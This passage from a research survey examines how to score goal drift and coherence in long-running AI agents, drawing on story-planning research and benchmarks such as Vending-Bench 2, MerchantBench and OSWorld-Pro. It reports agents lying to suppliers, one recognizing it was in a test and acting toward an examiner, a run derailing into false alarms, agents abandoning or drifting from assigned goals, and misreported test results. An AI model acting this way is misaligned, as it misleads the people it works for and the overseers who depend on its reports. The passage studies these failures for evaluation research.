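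A coder who recorded only whether events were linked would therefore miss the drift. The goal support scores of the two runs do differ, but 0.6 and 0.4 are only one action apart. The order of the actions is more informative, because the agent in the run with a detour leaves its goal while it waits for a delivery and then returns to it, while the agent in the other run never returns.

Actions can be necessary for one another and still have no purpose. Ware, Senanayake and Farrell (2023), in *Causal Necessity as a Narrative Planning Step Cost Function*, count an action in a story as necessary if the remaining actions would be impossible without it. If a character walks back and forth between a cottage and a crossroads, every walk but the last counts as necessary, because each one puts the character where the next one starts.

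The same test rejects some important actions. If a player goes to market, buys a potion and takes it home, the purchase fails the test because the player could still walk home without the potion. The test also doesn't account for motives. In a version of *Treasure Island*, Jim Hawkins spreads the rumour that sends Long John Silver to sea, but Silver could physically sail without hearing it. A program would make the same mistakes if it checked only whether an agent's later commands would still run after one step was removed.

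### A precedent in story generation

People who wrote story-generating programs faced a version of this problem long before language models became agents. They used planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a required outcome. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) gives the example of a story that must end with a king dead and a princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner might have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. The plan reaches the outcome, but a reader can't tell why she does either thing.

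Riedl and Young's solution is to require a reason for everything a character does. Each action must belong to what they call a frame of commitment and later work calls an intention frame. Ware and Young (2011), in *CPOCL*, write it as

$$\langle a,\; g,\; m,\; \sigma,\; T \rangle$$

where a is the character, g is the goal, m is the motivating event that gave the character this goal, σ is the step that achieves it, and T is the set of steps the character takes towards it, including σ. The motivating event has to come before all the steps in T. Accidents and forces of nature need no frame.

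The planner, called IPOCL, works backwards from the outcome. In one of Riedl and Young's examples, the story has to end with a corrupt president:

- IPOCL looks for an action that would corrupt the president and chooses a bribe from a villain.
- It then needs a reason for the villain to offer the bribe, so it picks one of the bribe's effects, control over the president, as the villain's goal. The starting situation supplies the motive, since it says that the villain wants control.
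- The villain needs money for the bribe, so IPOCL adds a hero who hands it over.
- The hero needs a reason too, so IPOCL has the villain coerce the hero.
- The coercion is also one of the villain's actions. IPOCL can put it in the same frame as the bribe, because it is how the villain gets the money.

An action that doesn't belong to any frame is called an orphan. If a plan reaches the outcome but contains orphans, IPOCL rejects it and searches for another.

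Riedl and Young separate the outcome the author wants from the goals the characters pursue. In their example, the author wants the president to become corrupt, and this happens as a result of the villain's pursuit of control. In the second shop log, cash likewise rises as the user wanted, although the agent was working on something else.

If every action must belong to an intention frame and unfinished frames are allowed, the shop run that drifted surprisingly passes the test, while the run that didn't drift fails. In the run with a detour, the restocking frame has the sold-out drinks as its motivating event and contains the price request, the order and the stocking. Reading about the festival is an orphan because nothing in the log gives a reason for it. In the run with a replaced goal, every action has a frame. Two actions belong to the search for customers, which the agent leaves unfinished,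 and three belong to the history, whose motivating event is event 6.

This happens because characters in stories may have one goal after another, and Riedl and Young wanted every action a character takes to make sense. To detect drift, a scorer must also require that each frame's goal serve the goal the user assigned.

### Did readers see the characters' reasons?

Riedl and Young tested their planner, IPOCL, on 32 computer science students. IPOCL and an ordinary planner each produced a story from the same starting material, loosely based on *Aladdin*. In both stories, the king Jafar marries Jasmine and a genie dies. Each student read one of the stories and rated possible answers to "why" questions about it on a scale from 1 to 4. One question was why Aladdin killed the dragon, and a possible answer was that Jafar had ordered him to fetch the magic lamp.

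QUEST, an established model of how people answer questions about stories, predicted which answers readers would rate as good or poor. If a story makes its characters' reasons clear, readers' ratings should match these predictions. Answers predicted to be good received an average rating of 3.20 with the IPOCL story and 2.99 with the other story, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Answers predicted to be poor averaged 1.19 and 1.30 respectively, a difference that was significant on a one-tailed test.

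These differences are small, and the IPOCL story was also longer and stated some intentions outright, for example that Aladdin wanted the genie to die. Riedl and Young doubt that either advantage affected the results, but the experiment used only one story from each planner, so it can't rule this out. Like the recall experiments, it also didn't test whether a character kept to one goal.

Students who read the ordinary planner's story varied much more in how they rated the good answers. Further analysis suggested that people tend to accept a reason for an action unless something in the story counts against it. A scorer with the same habit could connect almost any action in a log to the assigned goal, for example by reasoning that writing a festival history might bring in customers. To guard against this, the scorer could count an action as serving the goal only if the log shows the connection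 by the time the agent acts, either in the agent's reasoning or because the action does something the current plan plainly needs.

Even a strict coder has to choose among possible purposes. The bribe has four effects, and any of them could be the villain's reason. If a log contained five actions with four effects each, and each action could be aimed at one of its effects or at none, a coder could assign the purposes in 5⁵, or 3,125, ways.

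### The size of an event

Scores depend heavily on how finely the coder divides the log. Suppose the agent in the first log had written its festival history in ten separate edits, each building on the one before. The log would then have 21 events and 21 links. Goal support would drop from 0.6 to 0.21 and the outcome share from 0.83 to 0.48 for the same work. Mean connectivity would still be exactly 2.0, even though most of the actions were now off task.

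Researchers who divide agents' logs for other purposes do so in different ways. *HISR* (2026) instructs a language model to start a new segment when the agent's intention, subgoal or strategy changes, or when something significant happens in its surroundings, and to prefer many short segments to a few long ones. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) groups consecutive actions that carry out one small intention, such as opening a search bar and submitting a query. It labels each group's success as yes, no or uncertain, and keeps only the group's first and last screenshots. Dropping the other screenshots suits a memory system, but a scorer who did the same could miss a detour in the middle of a group.

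Dividing a log by intention is also nearly circular, because whoever marks where the agent's goal changes has already judged part of what the scores are supposed to measure. It seems safer to start with a mechanical rule, such as one event for each action and one for each observation, and to group events afterwards.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a format that would allow this. It groups a run's actions under short-term subgoals but requires every action, including mistakes and loops, to appear exactly once and in its original order. A separate list marks actions that depart from their group's subgoal. A scorer could draw causal links between the groups and calculate goal support from the individual actions. The marks would not be enough to detect drift, though, because each edit to the festival history fits the subgoal of writing one.

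Scoring a log also requires a rule for when an observation counts as an event. Ware and colleagues point out that psychologists may count the sentence "His soaked manual was almost unreadable" as an event, while planner designers would call it a state produced by the event of rain. A single directory listing can report hundreds of states. If each became an event, almost none would have links, and the causal scores would mostly measure how much text the agent's tools return.

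### Subtasks that run in parallel

Agents often work on several things at once. The shop agent might order drinks, negotiate its rent while it waits, and then stock the machine. Both *HISR* and *Consistent Plan-Act* require consecutive segments, which would split the restocking in two and make the second half seem to begin without a reason.

Intention frames avoid this because the steps in a frame don't have to be next to each other. A step can also belong to more than one frame, as when one phone call settles both the rent and a delivery time. For goal support, the scorer would count such a step once.

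Two subtasks can both serve the assigned goal and still interfere with each other. If the agent spends all its money on drinks and then can't pay the rent, every action still served the goal, so G is 1. Ware and Young would call this an internal conflict, in which one of a character's plans destroys a condition that another of its plans needs. Their planner keeps such conflicts because they make the story interesting, and it marks the steps the character intended but could not carry out. A scorer could list these conflicts alongside goal support, because they indicate poor planning rather than a changed goal.

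### Exploration that leads nowhere

A competent agent makes many unsuccessful enquiries, and the outcome share, R, counts them inconsistently. Suppose the shop agent also asks two other suppliers for a price, and neither has any drinks. If it asks all three at once, the two failed enquiries and their replies don't lead to the outcome, and R falls from 0.83 to 0.63. If it asks them one after another and finds the drinks last, each refusal causes the next enquiry, so all the enquiries lead to the outcome and R rises to 0.88. Goal support is 0.71 in both cases, because the agent made every enquiry to restock.

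IPOCL also had trouble with failed attempts, because every goal in its stories has to succeed. Later planners relaxed this requirement. In *Sabre*, Ware and Siler (2021) count an action as explained if the character believes it could begin a plan that would leave them better off, even if that belief is wrong. In their example, Tom walks to the market to buy medicine for his grandmother. The walk would still be explained if the merchant had already sold the medicine without Tom's knowledge. Ware and Siler cite earlier experiments in which audiences preferred stories whose characters acted on both their intentions and their beliefs.

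Their definition also excludes wasted steps. Tom can't plan to walk to the market, go home, walk back and then buy the medicine, because he could skip the first trip and still get what he wants. By the same rule, an agent that reads a file twice would get credit for the second reading only if it had reason to expect something new. The scorer has to judge this by what the agent knew. An agent whose context has been compacted may have lost the file's contents, in which case rereading it is sensible.

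However, *Sabre* can't represent the most common kind of exploration. Its characters must hold a definite belief about every fact, so Tom can't go to the market to find out whether the merchant has any medicine. Agents often make this kind of check. A rule for logs would need to accept an action if the agent expects it to succeed or if its result could change what the agent does next.

Some agent researchers already distinguish useful exploration from wasted steps. *DENSE* (2026) instructs its judge not to mark necessary exploration or debugging as ineffective merely because it produced no immediate result. Sun and colleagues label each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy. Exploratory actions reduce uncertainty or test a plausible possibility, while noisy ones repeat earlier work, break a constraint or head in the wrong direction. When their system replaced noisy steps before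 the agent carried them out, average scores on six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the best alternative method, so the labels seem to identify steps that hurt performance.

The labels are hard to tell apart without knowing how a run turned out. On 3,000 decisions, the best general-purpose model that Sun and colleagues tested scored 59.9% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight. The model they trained scored 70.5%. The reference labels came from an annotating model that had access to each run's outcome. A scorer judging what the agent was trying to do should not use the outcome, because an enquiry can be reasonable even if it fails.

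A scorer could therefore count exploratory actions towards goal support and report their share of all actions separately. An agent that spent 900 of its 1,000 actions exploring might be pursuing its goal throughout but making little progress.

### Justified changes of plan

Readers have little difficulty following a character who fails and then tries a different plan. *Goal Plans of Action and Inferences During Comprehension of Narratives* (Trabasso and Wiley, 2005) attributes this to readers' knowledge of how goals work. A score that treated every change of plan as drift would penalise agents for behaviour that readers find coherent.

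*Plan-Based Intention Revision* (Amos-Binks and Young, 2018) offers a rule for when a change of goal is justified. The rule is meant to produce story characters between two extremes. The "conscious rationalizer" adopts a goal only with an airtight plan for reaching it, while the "fairweather" character drops a goal at the first complication. A character reconsiders a goal when an event threatens a causal link in the plan for reaching it, and may drop the goal only if, as far as the character knows, no other plan would work. This second condition comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who argued in 1990 that a committed agent gives up a goal only when it believes that it has reached the goal or never can.

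Suppose the supplier tells the shop agent that it has no drinks. This threatens the plan to order from that supplier, so the agent should reconsider. If there are other suppliers, it should keep the subgoal of restocking and try one of them. If none has any drinks, it may drop the subgoal and sell snacks instead. In the log with the replaced goal, nothing had gone wrong with the search for customers when the agent took up the festival's history, so the change fails the rule's first condition.

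The rule is too strict for subgoals, though. An agent that finds it could earn twice as much from snacks should switch to them, even if it could still get drinks. It would make more sense to let agents swap subgoals freely, as long as the new one serves the same goal as the old, and to apply the strict rule only to the top-level goal of making money. Since an agent can always try to make more, it would then almost never be justified in dropping that goal on its own initiative.

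The user can still change the instruction. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a paper on how to formalise intentions, calls an agent fanatically committed if it keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal under other specified conditions. A new instruction from the user is an obvious condition, and the scorer would start a new goal hierarchy where that instruction appears in the log.

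Amos-Binks and Young propose to test their rule on readers but report no results. They plan to ask whether a character wanted the new goal because of the old one, a question that would also be useful for logs. Readers should say no if the character has really changed goals. The agent that turns from drinks to snacks wanted both for the sake of cash, but cash doesn't explain why the other agent turned to the festival's history.

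### Runs of different lengths

Nobody seems to have established how to correct these scores for length, and some obvious methods would go wrong. One is to divide the number of links by the number of possible pairs of events. In a simple chain of n events, where each causes only the next, this gives

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

which is 0.17 for 12 events and 0.002 for 1,000. The longer run would look almost unconnected, although both are unbroken chains. Mean connectivity behaves better, at 1.83 and 1.998.

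Goal support is a proportion, so it doesn't shrink automatically as a run gets longer, but it can hide where the unsupported actions are. An agent that takes a ten-action detour in the middle of a 100-action run scores 0.9. So does an agent that works on its goal for 900 actions and on something else for the last 100. A moving average over the latest k actions would separate them:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} g_j$$

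Here g_j is 1 if action j serves the assigned goal and 0 if it doesn't. With k set to 50, the first agent's score ends at or near 1, depending on when the detour ends, while the second agent's score falls to 0 and stays there for its last 51 actions. The window has to be longer than an ordinary detour, or any agent that does something else while it waits for a delivery will appear to have abandoned its goal. The length of an ordinary detour probably varies by type of task, and would have to be measured on runs whose agents are known to have kept their goals.

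## What do current long-horizon benchmarks measure?

Several benchmarks already test whether real agents stay coherent over long tasks. Depending on the benchmark, coherence can mean how much money an agent has left after a simulated year, how regularly it acts, how many subgoals it completes, or how long it goes without contradicting itself.

### The money left at the end

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), one of the best-known benchmarks, had agents run a vending machine business much like the one in the worked example. It gave them $500, a simulated machine with a $2 daily fee, and tools for emailing suppliers, stocking the machine and setting prices. These jobs are easy individually but hard to keep doing for months. An agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it could keep notes. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or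 fewer if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, for five hours. But in at least one run Sonnet sold nothing. Every model had runs that derailed, and the failures weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent believed that its orders had arrived before they had, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also wrongly thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, warned company executives of a critical failure and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee kept appearing on its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Most of these steps follow from the one before, so a causal network would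 probably show them as well connected. A record of facts would reveal the original mistake, because nothing in the log established that the goods had arrived.

The benchmark counted unsold stock at its wholesale price as part of net worth, which also affected which runs looked well managed. In Sonnet's best run by this measure, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, so part of its success was accumulated stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, the two leading models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500, and it was not Sonnet's best run by net worth.

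The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores an agent only on its bank balance after one simulated year, and the agent's instructions include this criterion. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat the agent, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

GPT-6 Astra led the public ranking in September 2026 with an average of $15,514.70. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484.21, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what the best agent earns.

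Readers cannot tell from a low balance why an agent earned so little. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.48, and 新智元 reports that it recognized it was in a test and remembered the paper that describes the benchmark. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. Because it placed only small orders, it did not get wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more than other agents for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation. The same balance could have come from an agent that sought profit but expected traps, or from one that was trying to please an examiner.

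A high balance can also hide how an agent behaved. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, not far behind GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for, while Astra never lied. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts.

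Goal support, the share of actions that serve the assigned goal, does not penalize these lies. A lie that lowers costs serves the goal of making money, so an agent can be perfectly coherent and still dishonest. To identify the lies, Andon Labs had to compare what an agent knew with what it wrote. They counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had deliberately invented the number. This is similar to the two records proposed for stale beliefs, one of the facts and one of what the agent's text implies.

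### Activity and profit

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines both what agents earn and what they do while running an online shop for 365 simulated days. Each agent has 26 tools and a catalogue of 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale site. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can offer up to 50 products at a time. Every 12 hours, it gets a decision window to search for products, change prices or check orders.

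The shop holds no stock. The agent pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the customer's payment only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, so the agent has to connect an outcome with a choice it made many decisions earlier. In a causal network of the run, the important links join events that are far apart in the log. An earlier benchmark, RetailBench, simulates a supermarket with a fixed range of 96 groceries, which Shi and colleagues describe as a simpler setting. RetailBench tests whether agents gather evidence, act on it and follow up later.

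MerchantBench tested eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal loop, and the other, Hermes, adds planning, long-term memory and code execution. Three people with no experience of online selling also each ran a shop for a simulated year.

To measure continued activity, the researchers look for the agent's laziest month. Thirty days contain 60 decision windows. If $w_p$ is the number of windows in the 30-day period p in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools, its sustained window rate is

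$$\text{SWR} = \min_{p} \frac{w_p}{60}$$

where p runs over every 30-day period in the year. A selection of their results shows how loosely this rate is connected to profit.

| Who ran the shop | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Sustained window rate | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 22.2% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 66.1% | 4,831 |
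| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.9 | 99.4% | 7,257 |
| A fixed rule | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct | 20.7 | 11.1% | 815 |

The highest-earning configuration made 27.3% of what the people did, and acted in only about 13 of the 60 windows in its weakest month. The fixed rule is a simple program that drops products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems, and picks replacements using keywords from a daily market report. It acts every day, but ended with less than half as much money as Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes. It still beat six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

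Across all 16 combinations, the sustained window rate and final net assets correlate at about 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few data points. An agent that only checked its balance twice a day would have a perfect sustained window rate. The total number of tool calls seems more informative, since Shi and colleagues report that agents with more calls tended to earn more, although with a wide spread.

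The ranking of the agents is less certain than the gap between agents and people. The results of Qwen3.7-Max's three runs with Hermes had a standard deviation equal to 55% of their average. The models tested also date from mid-2026, and newer ones would probably narrow the gap, since GPT-6 Astra earned 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2.

Sometimes the least active agent has the best result. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started real businesses with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 businesses lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Its loss was small because it had spent little. An agent that lost more while seriously trying to find customers might well score higher on a process measure.

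### Goal consistency and adaptation

Shi and colleagues divide long-term coherence into operational and strategic coherence. An agent is operationally coherent if it keeps running the shop and follows up on what it has done, which the sustained window rate roughly measures. It is strategically coherent if its decisions at different times still serve the long-term objective (goal consistency) and it keeps or changes its policy for good reasons as results come in (adaptation to evidence).

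Goal support is meant to measure almost exactly what MerchantBench calls goal consistency, but MerchantBench has no score for it and relies on examples from the logs. Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct gradually stopped looking for new products and mostly reacted to supplier problems. Checks on suppliers rose from 14% to 34% of its remaining tool calls. Each check would serve the goal of making money, so goal support could stay high while the agent neglected most of the business. Showing this narrowing would require counting the subgoals the agent was still pursuing.

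The clearest case of giving up is a run by Kimi K2.6 with Hermes. On day 104 the agent concluded that the shop could not recover, although it still had workable options. It then did nothing in the shop in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. Under Amos-Binks and Young's rule for story characters, which depends on what the character knows, giving up might be excusable if the agent sincerely believed that no plan would work. But the goal was to end the year with as much as possible, and an agent can always keep working towards such a goal.

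In other runs the agent kept its goal but acted on a false belief. Claude Opus 4.8 with Hermes decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but each product in the simulation has its own demand. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

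Both agents acted sensibly on what they believed, so their actions would count as serving the goal, and the fault would appear in the record of facts. Shi and colleagues discuss both cases as failures of adaptation, which seems right, but a single score for strategic coherence would not distinguish them from the agent that gave up.

Some actions look like departures from the goal but are good strategy. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the prices of reliable products, earning less on each sale, because trouble-free orders would raise the shop's rating, which brings more customers. A judge that looked only at the price cut might mark it as a mistake, while a goal hierarchy would place it under the subgoal of repairing the rating.

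The researchers do put a number on one kind of adaptation, which is whether an agent offers the right products at the right time of year. For each month m, let $S_m$ be the average popularity of the products on offer, as a percentile of the whole catalogue. Let $B_m$ be what that average would have been if the agent had offered its yearly mix of products in the same proportions every month, and let $H_m$ be the total hours for which it had products on offer. The gain from good timing is

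$$A = \frac{\sum_m H_m (S_m - B_m)}{\sum_m H_m}$$

Suppose heaters are at the 90th percentile in winter and the 10th in summer, and fans are the reverse. A shop that sells heaters for the six winter months and fans for the other six has an $S_m$ of 90 throughout and a $B_m$ of 50, so its gain is 40. A shop that sells equal numbers of both all year has a gain of 0, and one that sells fans in winter and heaters in summer has a gain of −40. Across the 48 runs, those with a higher gain tended to end with higher final assets.

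This formula helps balance measures that reward sameness. The shop that switches products twice a year changes its behaviour the most, and switching serves its goal. But the formula would give the same score to an agent that followed the seasons for reasons unrelated to profit.

### Labelling every step with a subgoal

The closest existing match to goal-attempt-outcome coding is *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It divides 305 office and desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. The benchmark includes only tasks in which the agent must complete each subgoal before starting the next.

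One example in the annotators' guidelines asks an agent to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. That makes four subgoals. For every step in an agent's run, annotators answer four questions in order:

- Which subgoal is the agent working towards?
- Is that subgoal feasible in the current environment?
- Does the step make observable progress towards it?
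- Does the step complete it?

If the agent clicks the button for a new slide and the slide appears, the step targets the second subgoal, which is feasible. The step also advances and completes that subgoal. In a story grammar, the subgoal is the goal, the steps aimed at it are the attempt, and the answers on progress and completion give the outcome. Each of the benchmark's roughly 16,800 steps has four answers, for a total of 67,264 labels.

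Two people labelled each run independently before comparing labels, so the agreement figures are better founded than most in story research. The table reports their agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. It also compares the macro-F1 scores (out of 100) of people and the best LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

| Question | Agreement between people (κ) | People (macro-F1) | Best LLM judge (macro-F1) |
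|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Complete? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

All four κ values are well above the rough estimate of 0.63 for causal links between neighbouring sentences. κ for subgoals is especially high partly because the rules make the choice easy. Annotators work from a list of subgoals, and each step can only continue the previous step's subgoal or move on to the next one, so they usually only have to decide when the agent moved on.

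The judge does well at identifying subgoals and completion, where people also agree most. It is much worse at judging feasibility and progress, which Wang and colleagues suggest are more subjective. A menu option can look impossible to find until someone opens the right submenu, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an edit that adds a feature but introduces a bug counts as progress.

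The judge also marked fewer steps as aimed at something infeasible than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. People marked 15.3% of steps this way, while the judge marked 9.7% when it used no reasoning and 5.1% when it used the most.

This weakness matters a great deal for judging commitment. A judge that misses most dead ends would tend to penalize agents for abandoning subgoals they could never have achieved, and would not penalize an agent that kept trying. Such persistence can waste many steps. By the judge's labels, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it tried, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

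The labels could also miss a change of goal. Annotators could answer "none" if a step served no subgoal, but they assigned one subgoal to 98.3% of steps in the labelled runs, two to 1.1%, three to 0.4% and four to 0.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so annotators must have chosen "none" rarely, if ever. The judge is even told to assign at least one subgoal to each step wherever possible.

Under these rules, agent D's tidying in the login example and agent C's genuine but fruitless search would probably both count as work on the login repair that made no progress. The judge would also have trouble scoring an agent that returns to an earlier subgoal to fix a mistake, because the judge's instructions forbid it to go back up the list.

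A long stretch without progress is still a useful warning. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal, though it eventually completed the task's subgoals. To use the labels to detect drift, researchers would need runs in which agents actually turn to something other than their goal, and judges that are allowed to report it.

Labelling long runs would also have to take less work. The runs in OSWorld-Pro average 55 steps and never exceed 149, and labelling them took more than 5,000 hours. At that rate, labelling a single 1,000-step run would take about 300 hours. The best judge labelled the whole collection for about $250, so it is worth fixing its blind spots.

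### Keeping facts and plot commitments

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tests consistency directly, but only in agents that tell stories. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns the plots of 100 films into interactive fiction. One model narrates, and another plays a character who tries to skip ahead or deny what has already happened. A third model checks every reply.

The auditor keeps a ledger of facts. When a fact changes, it keeps the old version but marks it as no longer true, so that it can tell outdated statements from current ones. The auditor also checks three kinds of plot commitment: conditions that must stay true for part of the story, such as a character remaining undercover; events that must occur in a given order; and events that must occur before the story can succeed. The run ends at the first confirmed contradiction, or after 100 turns.

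GPT-5.2 went the longest without contradictions of the six models tested, and 42% of its stories still had none after 20 turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of runs contradicted an established fact, and 24% to 54% broke a plot commitment. Newer models would probably last longer, since those tested are about a year old or older.

A narrator that lasts more turns does not necessarily cover more of the plot. GPT-5.2 averaged 33 turns but covered only 9.9% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 16 turns and covered 15.4%. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini reached the 100-turn limit without a contradiction in 19 stories, but it left at least one commitment unfulfilled in each of them. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen, much as an agent with real money can limit its losses by doing no business.

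Better memory improved some kinds of consistency and worsened others. When GPT-4o-mini used a system that summarises its working memory in layers, the share of runs with a broken plot commitment fell from 26% to 4%. Conflicts with established facts hardly changed, going from 60% to 59%. Replies that ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%, perhaps because the summaries lost details of the player's actions. An agent that compacts its history might retain its main goal but lose the user's latest request.

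The audit was fairly reliable. Experts who reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini disputed only four, and in all four a fact might legitimately have changed. Three auditing models found factual conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of the runs GPT-4o-mini narrated. They agreed less on broken commitments, which they found in 26%, 32% and 41% of runs.

To work on ordinary agents, the method would have to record in its ledger only facts that come from the environment or the user, and treat the agent's statements as claims to check. The auditor can take facts from a narrator's own words because a door in a story is locked if the narrator says it is, but a coding agent may say that the tests pass when they don't.

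### Benchmarks and story measures compared

The table compares these benchmarks with the story measures. The last column is about an agent replacing its assigned goal with another without saying so, like the shop agent that took up local history. None of the benchmarks is designed to tempt agents into doing this, as goal-drift tests are, and none traces a failure back to the step that caused it, as failure-attribution research tries to do.

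| Measure | What gets a score | Where the goal comes from | Use of causal links | Would it notice a changed goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | The final bank balance | The agent's instructions | None | No, a lower balance could have many causes |
| MerchantBench | Final assets, activity and seasonal timing | The agent's instructions | None in the scores | Only if a person reads the log |
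| OSWorld-Pro | Each step | The task, divided into subgoals by a model and corrected by people | An assumed order of subgoals, with no links between steps | Probably only as a lack of progress |
| NCP-Bench | Each reply by the narrator | A film plot | Rules about the order of events | Only if a commitment is broken or left unfulfilled |
| Causal network | Each event and its links | The story, where a goal is one event among others | All types of link | No, it scored the drifting shop agent higher |
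| Goal-attempt-outcome coding | Each episode | The character, as stated or inferred | Implied within an episode | No, a new goal simply starts a new episode |
| Record of facts | Each fact an action relies on | Not needed | None | No, but it would catch outdated beliefs |
| Goal support | Each action | The user's instruction | Motivational links only | Yes in principle, but nobody has tested it |

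## How do researchers measure whether an agent keeps its goal?

Goal-drift tests give an agent a goal, expose it to something that might draw it away, and measure how far its actions depart from that goal. They address a gap in long-horizon benchmarks such as MerchantBench, which defines goal consistency but does not score it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the measures proposed so far as early-stage and not standardised.

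### A trading test with competing goals

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, in which language models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent saw new prices and bought or sold shares. The researchers sorted the stocks beforehand into those that suited the assigned goal and those that suited a competing goal, such as profit, so they could score every purchase without relying on the agent's stated motives.

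The agent comes under pressure from news of successful competitors, emails from dissatisfied investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. Once it starts to drift, it also receives favorable news about its new strategy. None of these messages includes an instruction to change its goal.

In another version of the test, goal switching, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit as a means to its emissions goal until the fund meets a target, and then to return to cutting emissions. The agent has to notice for itself when the fund has met the target.

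To score drift through action, the researchers compare the test run with a baseline run that has no pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal, the score is

$$D_{\text{action}} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in these stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Leaving money uninvested also lowers φ, so it counts as drift.

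Drift through inaction applies only to goal switching. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that suit the temporary goal, the score is

$$D_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\; \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

Suppose the agent goes back to buying only low-emission stocks but never sells its oil shares. Those shares end up as 70% of its portfolio, compared with 10% in the baseline run, so it scores 0.6 for inaction even though every new purchase fit its goal.

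All four models tested, which were from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager would normally consider investors' wishes.

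Goal switching caused more drift, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, and only through inaction. Across models, inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the agent's history. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift usually fell sharply, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They see this as suggestive evidence that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour. But an agent that imitates random strings can't use its trading tools, so it can get the maximum drift score without adopting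 another goal.

The test works only if the researchers know the goal and can sort every stock in advance. A goal hierarchy drawn from the log would also require knowing the assigned goal, but it could account for the agent's reasons. If an agent bought oil shares so that the dividends could pay for solar shares, the purchase would count as drift in the trading score, but researchers could place it under the emissions goal in a goal hierarchy.

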